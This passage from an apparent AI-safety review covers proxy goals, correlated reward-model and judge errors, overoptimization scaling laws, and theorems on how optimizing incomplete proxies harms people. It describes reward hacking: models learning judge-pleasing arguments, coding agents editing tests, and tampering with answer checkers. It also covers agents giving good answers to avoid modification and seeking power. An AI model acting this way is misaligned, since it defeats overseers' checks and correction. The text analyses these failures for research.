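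Kurth-Nelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups. If everyone in an evolving population of rock-paper-scissors players always plays rock, a newcomer that always plays paper will take over, and will later be replaced by one that always plays scissors. The population cycles through the same three strategies without improving, whereas a varied population forces its members to find better ones.

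These examples are not measurements. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* describes an experiment in which simulated agents had to keep several bodily variables in balance. Agents built from sub-agents, each responsible for one need, met their overall needs better than agents built as a single learner. Because meeting the needs was itself the target, the experiment shows only that separate drives can be a good way to satisfy a set of needs. It does not show that satisfying them serves a further target after the environment changes.

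Whether an agent with several proxies does better than an agent with one also depends on which one. An agent that seeks only the cheese will do better than one that seeks both the cheese and the corner, so extra proxies can make an agent worse. They are worth having when nobody can say in advance which goal will still work after the environment changes. Even then, they help only if they don't all fail together, the agent combines them in a way that lets the working ones influence what it does, and something corrects the agent when its proxies mislead it.

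### Proxies that go wrong together

If the CoinRun agent had learned both "go right" and "reach the wall at the end of the level", moving the coin away from the wall would stop both goals from leading it to the coin. "Go right" and "reach something yellow" would be a safer pair, because moving the coin would affect only the first goal and repainting it would affect only the second.

A simple model shows how much this matters. An agent scores each option by averaging n proxies with equal weights. A proxy's error is the gap between its score for an option and the option's real value for the target. The errors average zero, each has variance s² (a measure of spread), and any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) cross terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives

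variance of the average's error = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The square root of this, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. With s = 1, it comes to:

| Number of proxies | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Four independent proxies halve the error of a single proxy, but at r = 0.5, four proxies reduce it only to 0.79 of its original size, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.71. In general, n correlated proxies reduce the error as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, four proxies are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

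A single change in the environment can raise r. For example, an agent that plans a restaurant's menus might be meant to serve good food but judge its menus by bookings, reviews, tips and queue length. Errors in these proxies usually have separate causes, such as rain shortening the queue or one generous party raising the tips. If a popular television series then films an episode there, fans may arrive who love any dish named after a character, and all four proxies will overrate the menus that include those dishes.

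Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error in a way that fits this case. If each proxy's error is a shared part plus an independent part of its own, then

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / n

Suppose each proxy's own variance stays at 1 and the fans add a shared variance of 1. Each proxy's total variance then doubles to 2, and r rises from 0 to 0.5. A single proxy's typical error grows from 1 to 1.41, while that of the average of four proxies more than doubles, from 0.50 to 1.12. Averaging now removes only about a fifth of a single proxy's typical error, down from half before the fans were added.

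The shared error causes this damage only because it differs between menus. If the fans came no matter what the restaurant served, every menu would score higher by the same amount, and the agent would choose the same menu as before.

Choosing the option with the highest score increases the error, because the proxies often overrate that option. Afrin and Shihab prove that if an agent picks the highest-scoring of K options, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, it overrates its choice by at most √(2v × log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the proxies' average score. With 32 menus, this limit is 1.3 before the fans arrive and 2.9 afterwards.

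Watching the four proxies for disagreement would give no warning. The amount of disagreement depends only on their own errors, so it stays the same when the fans arrive. If all four rate the themed menus a point higher, the menus may really be a point better, or all four ratings may be a point too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot tell these cases apart from the scores alone.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured r for the goals inside a trained agent, and an agent may not average its goals at all. Still, there is good reason to expect r to be high, because all of an agent's goals come from the same training, in which each led to reward under the same conditions. If some condition never varied, such as the coin's place at the end of the level, several goals may depend on it and can fail together when it changes. This is the main objection to relying on a variety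 of proxies.

### Shared errors among reward models and judges

Researchers have measured shared errors in a related case, ensembles of reward models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Designers use its scores as the reward when they train a language model. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Reward models are proxies in the training signal, not goals inside the agent. A language model trained on five of them receives one combined score and could learn any goal that raises it. The comparison is useful because reward models also undergo a distribution shift. As training changes the language model, they have to score answers unlike those they learned from.

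In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger model as a stand-in for human judgement. Combining the five almost always worked better than using one. They also mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. Picking the answer with the highest average score then led to worse answers, as judged by the larger model, once there were enough to pick from. Picking the answer whose lowest score was highest avoided this.

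*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used people's actual preferences and reached a more mixed conclusion. It tested ensembles of five reward models. In some, the members shared a pretrained network and differed only in the final stage of training, while in others they differed from the start of pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns from large amounts of text. On one summarising task, a single reward model picked summaries that beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for those with separate pretraining.

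All of these reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers. They disagreed more about the answers of a language model that had trained on their scores, especially if the reward models had been pretrained differently. Averaging their scores helped because their separate errors partly cancelled. But on some features, all the reward models made the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

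Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline answers but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. Training can push a language model towards answers that all the reward models overrate. So r, measured across all answers, can fall after a shift even while the language model moves towards the few kinds of answer that every reward model gets wrong.

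Later work on judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers, shows how large the overlap can be. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of several judges' combined verdict. If each judge is right 84 per cent of the time, four independent judges together are right 98 per cent of the time. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, four together are right 90 per cent of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise the accuracy above 92 per cent.

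Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts it. The right answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even allowing for the difficulty of the questions, a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but the real panel was right 72 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The last four judges added only 0.22 of a vote. On a second set of questions, the best judge alone scored 84.2 per cent and the panel 77.7 per cent.

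Common origins explain part of the overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still did better than any of its members. The errors of two judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. This difference, together with the effect of separate pretraining, supports Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' claim that the members of a group need to develop apart before they can usefully work together. The goals inside one network develop in the same weights and from the same experience, so they may well have more in common than two judges from different companies.

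*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what averaging reward models can achieve. Suppose a designer trains a language model on the average of n reward models drawn from the same training process. As n grows, the result approaches what the designer would get from that process's average reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The language model therefore ends up as good as one trained on the true reward if the process is unbiased, but a larger ensemble only reproduces any bias in the process more exactly.

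Using four judges from different model families also failed to keep a model's answers accurate in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). A small language model was trained on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the judges' average confidence that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned stock forms of argument that most of the judges accepted whether or not the answer was right.

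Greater variety also requires more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles often take extra computation to train or run. One design reduces this by having all the members share a single network with separate final layers, but the shared network gives their errors another common source.

### How the agent combines its goals

Even if an agent's proxies err separately, the sound ones help only if they can influence what the agent does. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two drives, A and B, which have so far been equally easy to satisfy. The environment then changes so that each unit spent on A brings four times as much satisfaction as before. An agent that simply adds up its satisfaction from spending a units on A and b units on B maximises 4a + b, so it spends all 10 units on A.

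Now suppose that a drive's value to the agent grows with the square root of its satisfaction, so the agent maximises √(4a) + √b. At the best split, a little more effort adds the same value on either drive, which means 1/√a = 1/(2√b), or a = 4b. The agent therefore puts 8 units into A and 2 into B.

If A became easier but still serves the target, spending more on it may be exactly right. But if A became easier because the agent can now satisfy it without helping the target, only the effort on B counts. The agent that adds up its satisfaction then does nothing for the target, while the one with square-root returns still gives it 2 units. Other rules lead to very different splits.

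| How the drives combine | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 0 |
| Square-root returns | 8 | 2 |
| Satiable: each drive stops at a satisfaction of 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Veto: only the less satisfied drive counts | 2 | 8 |
| Context: each drive is active half of the time | 5 | 5 |

With square-root returns, A still displaces B as A becomes easier, but more gradually. If A becomes a hundred times easier instead of four times, B receives only 0.1 units.

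Satiable drives hold up better against this kind of change. The easier A becomes, the sooner the agent has enough of it, and in the example 3.75 units of effort are left over. The weakness is that the drives' limits were learned under the old conditions. If the target now requires more of B, the agent will stop too early even though it has effort to spare.

A veto protects the target as long as at least one drive gives a bad option a low score. It fails if every drive scores a bad option too high, and it also gives a broken drive a lot of influence over the agent. For example, suppose A stays the same and B becomes a hundred times harder to satisfy. An agent that attends only to its less satisfied drive will spend 9.9 units on B and 0.1 on A, and will barely satisfy either drive.

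If drives are active only in certain contexts, their influence depends on how often the environment triggers them, not on how easy they are to satisfy. If the same change makes A's trigger present all the time, and A takes priority whenever it is active, A will get all 10 units.

This model is also an illustration. Its figures depend on the formulas, and nobody has shown that a trained network divides its effort according to any of them. But the model shows that two agents with the same proxy goals can react to the same change in opposite ways, so knowing an agent's proxies is not enough to predict what it will do.

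The evidence from reward models and judges suggests that no rule for combining scores can make up for shared errors. Coste and colleagues got good results both from taking the lowest score, which works like a veto, and from subtracting a penalty when the reward models disagreed. But Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the plain average usually the best or close to it. The more sophisticated ways of counting votes that Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the right answers.

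Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. None was reliably better than the plain average, which chose a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because the model that wrote the answers was so weak that only 41 per cent of the problems had a correct answer to choose.

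### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* gives direct evidence of context-dependent goals inside one trained agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent, a network, in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in a 5 × 5 block in the upper right corner. The paper reports tests in 5,239 new mazes where the cheese lay outside that block and the route to it branched off from the route to the corner, so the network could not pursue both. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

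Three distances helped to predict which way the agent would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps along the path from the fork to the cheese. A formula using all three was right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. Dropping either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

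The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an ideal cheese-seeker, because it cannot walk through walls. The network seems to head for the cheese partly because the cheese looks close in the picture.

The goal of reaching the cheese kept the network closer to the target than the corner goal alone would have. Two other networks in the series, trained with the cheese fixed in the corner or within a 2 × 2 block, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. But the cheese goal helped least where the corner was most misleading. In all 13 networks trained on regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, the further the cheese was from the corner, the less likely the network was to pursue it.

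The 71.4 per cent figure therefore applies only to that mix of mazes. The same network would probably do much worse if most of the mazes had the cheese far from the corner. To judge an agent like this, we need to know what triggers each of its goals and how often those triggers will occur in the new environment.

The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through it track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in these 128 channels often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese.

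The researchers then tried to change the strength of each goal. Subtracting the pattern of activity that the cheese produced made the network much less likely to pursue the cheese, but adding more of that pattern had no effect. Adding a corner pattern drew the network to the corner more often, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. The two edits that failed were the ones that would have helped a designer who wants the agent to reach the cheese. The researchers could make both effective edits at once, which suggests that the two goals are at least partly separate inside the network.

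### Whether feedback corrects the agent

If an agent keeps learning after a change, new experience may correct its proxies, but only if it provides information about the target that does not come from those proxies. In the restaurant, counting bookings and tips again would only reinforce the mistake, whereas serving a few meals to experienced cooks who had never seen the series could reveal it.

Even a small amount of such information can help considerably. In another of Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the model learning mathematics judged its own answers. With no outside information, its accuracy eventually collapsed, as it did with four judges. When the researchers included the right answer in 10 per cent of the judging prompts, accuracy stayed stable through long training. With only 1 per cent, it declined slightly, which was still better than the result with four judges. The effect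 resembles that of placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels.

The problems in this experiment stayed the same, and only the model's answers changed. After a change in the environment, the correct answers would have to come from the new conditions, because correct answers stored before the change would not reveal an error that appears only after it.

Outside checks also have errors. If the experienced cooks are inconsistent, their mistakes will look just like an error shared by all four of the restaurant's proxies, because the agent compares every proxy with the same verdict. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by using two checks whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the proxies' errors.

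Two such checks are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families as checks on other judges. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where one tended to rank highly what the other ranked low. Precision also requires a lot of data. With 80 pairs of mathematics answers, their method for guaranteeing a limit on the error gave one too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

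Even accurate feedback may leave an agent's old proxies in place, as it did when Brown and Young retrained maze agents. Agents whose goals had included more colours and shapes also went on to pursue more kinds of object. An agent that receives feedback after each of several changes in its environment could therefore accumulate proxies instead of replacing them.

Feedback also has to arrive before the damage becomes permanent. It came too late for Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent when the trees could not grow back. An agent whose proxies fail together can do a lot of harm before the first correction, so how quickly that correction comes matters as much as its accuracy.

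## Judging the same agent when its abilities grow

A proxy can also stop serving the target when only the agent's abilities change. For example, a coding agent may have learned to make tests pass when its designers wanted working programs. As it becomes more able, it may search harder among the programs it could already write and find more that pass the tests without working. It may gain new options, such as editing the tests. Or it may learn something that changes which actions best serve its goal, such as that nobody looks at a program once the tests have passed.

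A tester can study the effect of more search now by letting the current agent choose from more candidates. New options and new knowledge are harder to study because they are distribution shifts that the agent causes itself. For example, how an agent behaves when it cannot edit the tests is little evidence of what it would do if it could.

### Searching harder for the same proxy

The best measurements of the effects of harder search come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. When they optimised language models against these proxies, the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, which they call overoptimisation.

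They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a language model's answers have moved from its original ones. With reinforcement learning, the gold-standard reward gained is roughly

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and how much data it learned from. Reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time log d = α/β. At that point d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, so a designer who overshoots a little loses only part of the gain.

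*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits language models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

A more able language model does not necessarily overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues found that larger models performed better overall and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold-standard scores was very similar for all sizes. The gold-standard score also peaked at about the same divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, overoptimisation depended on how far the optimisation went rather than on model size.

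How far is safe depends on how much the designer knows about the target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a designer who has M comparisons between pairs of answers. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. If the designer allows a divergence of K, the average gain over an uninformed choice is at most

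σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The designer knows nothing about the rest, so the data can at most support picking the best of those 2pM. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, this limit is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow only as fast as log(pM), since further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

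They tested the prediction with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward reached, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

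These findings concern proxies in the training signal. By analogy, a learned goal shaped by only a few separating situations should tolerate less optimisation than one shaped by many, but the experiments did not test goals inside an agent.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains in general terms why true value eventually falls. It describes the world as a list of features that people want more of. A state of the world is possible only if it uses no more resources than are available, and each feature has a minimum level. The agent's goal counts only some of the features, and the agent keeps changing the world until it can't score any higher on that goal.

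Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting its goal, and spend the freed resources on a feature its goal includes. This would raise its score, so the state was not final.

One of their examples is a system that ranks posts for users. People care equally about four features: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these features can add up to at most 100. Suppose each has a minimum of 0 and the system starts with them at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. It maximises revenue and engagement, taking equally from diversity and well-being when it runs out of spare resources. The total first rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, and anyone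 who stopped watching then would think the proxy was perfect. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at 0.

The proxy helped at first because it happened to include the features that were in short supply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra value it yields per unit of resources, which here is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first increases value. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources in the same direction reduces value.

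The theorem assumes that lowering any feature frees resources for the others. In practice, the ranking system might need a healthy community to keep users coming back, in which case destroying the community would reduce revenue. The agent would then protect well-being as a means to its own goal, but only until it became capable enough to earn the revenue another way.

### Where maximising the proxy leads

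Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies the same model with a smaller example. There are two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. People value x + y, and the possible states are those where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has x = y = 3.32, which gives a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises x alone pushes y down to 0. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both 4.25. The table shows what happens when such an agent starts from x = 3 and y = 3.

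| Stage | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of y given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All of y given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Turning the first unit of beauty into happiness adds 0.42 to happiness and turning the last adds only 0.08, but the agent converts both because its goal gives no weight to beauty. A less able agent that could use spare resources but could not turn beauty into happiness would stop at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible.

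Greater ability can also enlarge the budget. If the agent finds a way to raise the limit from 20 to 200, maximising x alone gives a total of 7.64, which is better than anything possible before. The best total is now 13.29, so the agent's regret has grown from 2.4 to about 5.7, but people are still better off than when the agent started. This conclusion assumes that enough happiness can make up for the loss of all beauty. If y stood for breathable air, no amount of x would make up for losing it.

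Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, which they call compactness, under which optimising any incomplete proxy becomes arbitrarily harmful. For every level of value, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. The condition does not depend on the features' minimum values. If it holds, optimisation eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough.

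Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough to do any harm. In the happiness example the condition holds, but an agent that starts from x = 2 and y = 2 raises the total from 4 to 4.25 by maximising x alone. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a floor, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with

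1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which ranks all states in exactly the same order but never falls below 0. The agent does the same damage as before by people's own ranking, although compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state that is best for people, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

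By the first theorem, an agent that fully maximises the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves people worse off than when it started if Actual Balance holds. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Actual Balance holds from x = y = 3, where the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not from x = y = 2. Both conditions require less measurement than compactness does, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank.

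Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging an agent because it compares having the agent with having no agent. It explains why the same proxy can improve a neglected area but be disastrous in one where people have already achieved a reasonable balance. Both conditions describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon an agent gets there or how capable it has to be.

### An agent that values everything people value

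A designer might hope to avoid these failures by making the agent's values similar enough to people's. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent could pass each of three tests of similarity and still cause a catastrophe.

In their model, a number k measures the agent's optimisation power. At k = 0, the agent leaves the probabilities of different states of the world unchanged. As k grows, the average outcome never gets worse by the agent's values, and in the limit the agent reaches states at or near the top of its ranking. Its values are catastrophic if this process always takes the average value for people to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation. They are partially catastrophic if the average value for people always ends at or below some chosen level.

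#### Agreement about most states

Suppose there are finitely many states, people and the agent both rate them from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which they disagree. If people rate no state 1 and do not rate all states the same, a catastrophic agent can pass any test that permits even one disagreement. It only has to rate the state people consider worst as 1 and agree with people about the rest.

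Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because the trains then crash. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but rates the crash at 1. To see the effect of growing ability, we can use one of their methods of optimisation, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × the agent's rating) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four outcomes are equally likely at first, the results are:

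| Optimisation power, k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The agent's values are the same in every row, but at k = 1 a tester who looked only at average results would hardly notice a problem.

More switches make the test harder to apply. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a disagreement about one setting affects less than 0.1 per cent of them. This is somewhat less of a problem if people consider several states perfect and use at least three different ratings. A catastrophic agent must then misjudge every perfect state and overrate the worst one, because otherwise it might settle in a perfect state.

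#### Close agreement on random samples

Cross and colleagues consider a test that draws states at random from a continuously varying world. An agent passes if the probability that its rating differs from people's by more than a tolerance α is below β. Both ratings must be continuous, and each must reach 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. A catastrophic agent can pass however small α and β are.

The proof starts from people's own ratings and adds a spike at the worst state, so that the agent rates that state 1. The spike can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on it. An agent with enough optimisation power will still find it, because it searches for the highest rating.

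It would help to have a stricter guarantee that the agent's rating differs from people's by at most δ in every state. The agent would then rate the state people like best at least 1 − δ. It would rate its own favorite state at least as high, so people would rate that state at least 1 − 2δ. But nobody can check every state, and a narrow spike in the agent's rating doesn't change its ratings in the states people do check.

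#### Agreement about what matters

The third test requires the agent to value every feature that people value and to always prefer more of each. This rules out the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied, so an agent that passes can be wrong only in how it trades features off against each other.

Here the result depends on what Cross and colleagues call optimising states, in which one feature can go up only if another goes down. A partially catastrophic agent can pass if and only if people rate some optimising state at or below the chosen level. Every optimising state is the favourite of some agent that wants more of every feature.

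One example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. It has accurate figures for both and a fixed budget, which it can spend on expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. One agent that passes the test gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible, even though it would prefer happier customers whenever that didn't mean serving fewer meals.

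The happiness example shows how large the error in trade-offs has to be. Suppose the agent values both x and y but counts one unit of x as worth w units of y. It then most prefers the state where 2^x = w × 2^y.

| Worth of x relative to y, w | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

An agent that gives happiness double weight loses very little, but one that gives it nineteen times the weight ends up with exactly the same outcome as if it gave beauty no weight.

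Small errors can matter a lot when the possible states have a different shape. Suppose that people value 2a + b, that the agent values a + 2b, and that a + b can be at most 10. The agent makes 10 units of b, worth 10 to people, when 10 units of a would have been worth 20 to them. An agent that valued b 1 per cent more than a would do the same, because each extra unit of b displaces one unit of a, however much b the agent has already made. So a designer who has correctly listed everything people care about still needs to know how the trade-offs between those things change at the extremes, where a more able agent is likely to go.

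#### Whether training would produce such agents

All three theorems prove that dangerous proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly, and they call the spike in their second proof unnatural. Ordinary training would not obviously reward an agent for giving its highest rating to one narrow region around the worst state. A total catastrophe under the third test also requires an oddly shaped set of possible states.

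Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires knowing how probable each proxy is before testing. If we make the natural assumption that simpler proxies are more probable, the estimate depends on the language used to describe the proxies, because that language determines which ones are simple. A suitable choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would therefore need a measure of simplicity that matches what real training favours.

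As Aouad and colleagues describe it, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal model in which an agent that pursues an objective over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. That probability carries over to a trained agent only if, after training, the agent's goal reflects as little information about the outcomes as the model assumes.

The theorems therefore give good reason to reject a guarantee of the form "the agent's values are 99.9 per cent similar to ours, so it is safe at any level of ability", but they are a poor basis for predicting that a particular agent will fail.

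### New options and new knowledge

So far, the set of possible outcomes has mostly stayed fixed while the agent got better at reaching those it prefers. One influential argument from 2024 concerns an agent that discovers new outcomes as it works. It is about AI systems able to do original science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, and it goes as follows:

1. People can specify such a task only by its result, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
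2. The work involves many unforeseen obstacles. A system that gets past all of them is well described as choosing actions for the sake of their results.
3. It will need facts and skills that were not in its training. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had to invent a new way of estimating complicated integrals by random sampling.
4. The system will have to direct much of this learning itself, since people who approved every step would slow it down enormously.
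5. It will therefore consider plans unlike any that training rewarded or penalised. How its goal ranks those plans depends on how the goal happens to generalise.

According to the argument, a goal that looked right in training could lead to different behavior in several ways once the agent becomes more capable. For example, a system that runs a factory may come to value influence over employees because influence helps it run the factory. If this remains a small part of its goal, it makes little difference in training. But it could matter a lot if the system later had the chance to gain a great deal of power easily, much as an agent that simply adds up its drives puts all its effort into whichever drive has become easiest to satisfy.

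*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight confusion of this kind can have severe consequences. In its main example, reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then wait a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A faulty reward function also gives M/20 for each step spent at a useful intermediate point. Suppose M is 100, the wait is 1,000 steps and there are no other rewards. An agent that keeps returning to the goal then averages about 0.1 per step, while one that never leaves the intermediate point averages 5. The fault here is in the reward, but an agent that had learned the same mixture of values would behave the same way if it could stay at the intermediate point indefinitely.

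New knowledge can change an agent's behaviour without changing its values. Suppose training penalises a system whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. The system might learn to dislike tampering, or it might learn the false belief that tampering does not work. The false belief produces the same behaviour until the system finds out that tampering works. This second case is a form of the suboptimality alignment described earlier, where an agent behaves well because of a mistake.

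Restrictions can also fail as a system becomes more able. Training might give a system the goal of making money and add a block on any action that looks like theft, leaving the goal itself unchanged. A more able system could find a plan that the block does not detect, such as hiring someone else to steal. The argument's analogy is a chess program that has learned to keep its bishops far apart. This habit guides the program's play when it searches briefly, but a longer search finds winning moves that break the habit.

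#### Objections to the argument

Listing many ways for a goal to go wrong does not show that any of them is probable. In the argument, each is a further degree of freedom, so the intended goal is only a small part of the space of possible goals. But as with Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the likely outcome depends on which goals training favours, and training could favour the intended one.

A second objection is that training tends to strengthen whatever produced a successful answer, including the agent's motives. If a system with modest abilities already wants to help people, and solves mathematics problems for that reason, training on mathematics should strengthen that wish along with the skill. On this view, abilities can grow a long way without weakening the goal. But if the system gives good answers for some other reason, such as to avoid modification, training would strengthen that reason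 instead. So the order in which an agent acquires its goals and its abilities may matter a good deal.

The step about self-directed learning is partly a claim about what designers will choose. They could insist on approving what the system learns and accept slower research. Proponents of the argument agree that this would be safer, but they doubt that the system would then be useful enough for the hardest tasks. Whether the shift happens unsupervised therefore depends on how much speed designers will give up.

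The conclusion also holds only if the system remains competent. A goal that changes erratically as the system learns could make it stop working, which would be a capability failure. The argument's assumption that the system completes its task excludes this case. The assumption is reasonable for deciding which successful systems to worry about, but it leaves open how often training would produce a competent system with the wrong goal rather than a broken one.

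### Telling the target from the proxy

Greater ability may also bring an agent closer to the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller language models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A larger model can presumably recognise more of the features that make an answer good, so it relies less on crude ones. Similarly, the maze network that seemed to judge the cheese's distance in a straight line might do better if it could judge the route more accurately.

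Greater ability helps only if the agent uses the proxy as evidence of the target. Suppose one agent wants good answers and judges them by length, while another just wants long answers. The two behave alike as long as neither can judge quality directly. Once they can, the first will start writing better answers, and the second will use its new understanding to write longer ones that its readers still accept. A tester can try to tell them apart by giving each agent clear evidence that a short answer is better and seeing whether it changes its choice. Capable language models usually understand well what their designers want, but that does not show which kind of agent they are.

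### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

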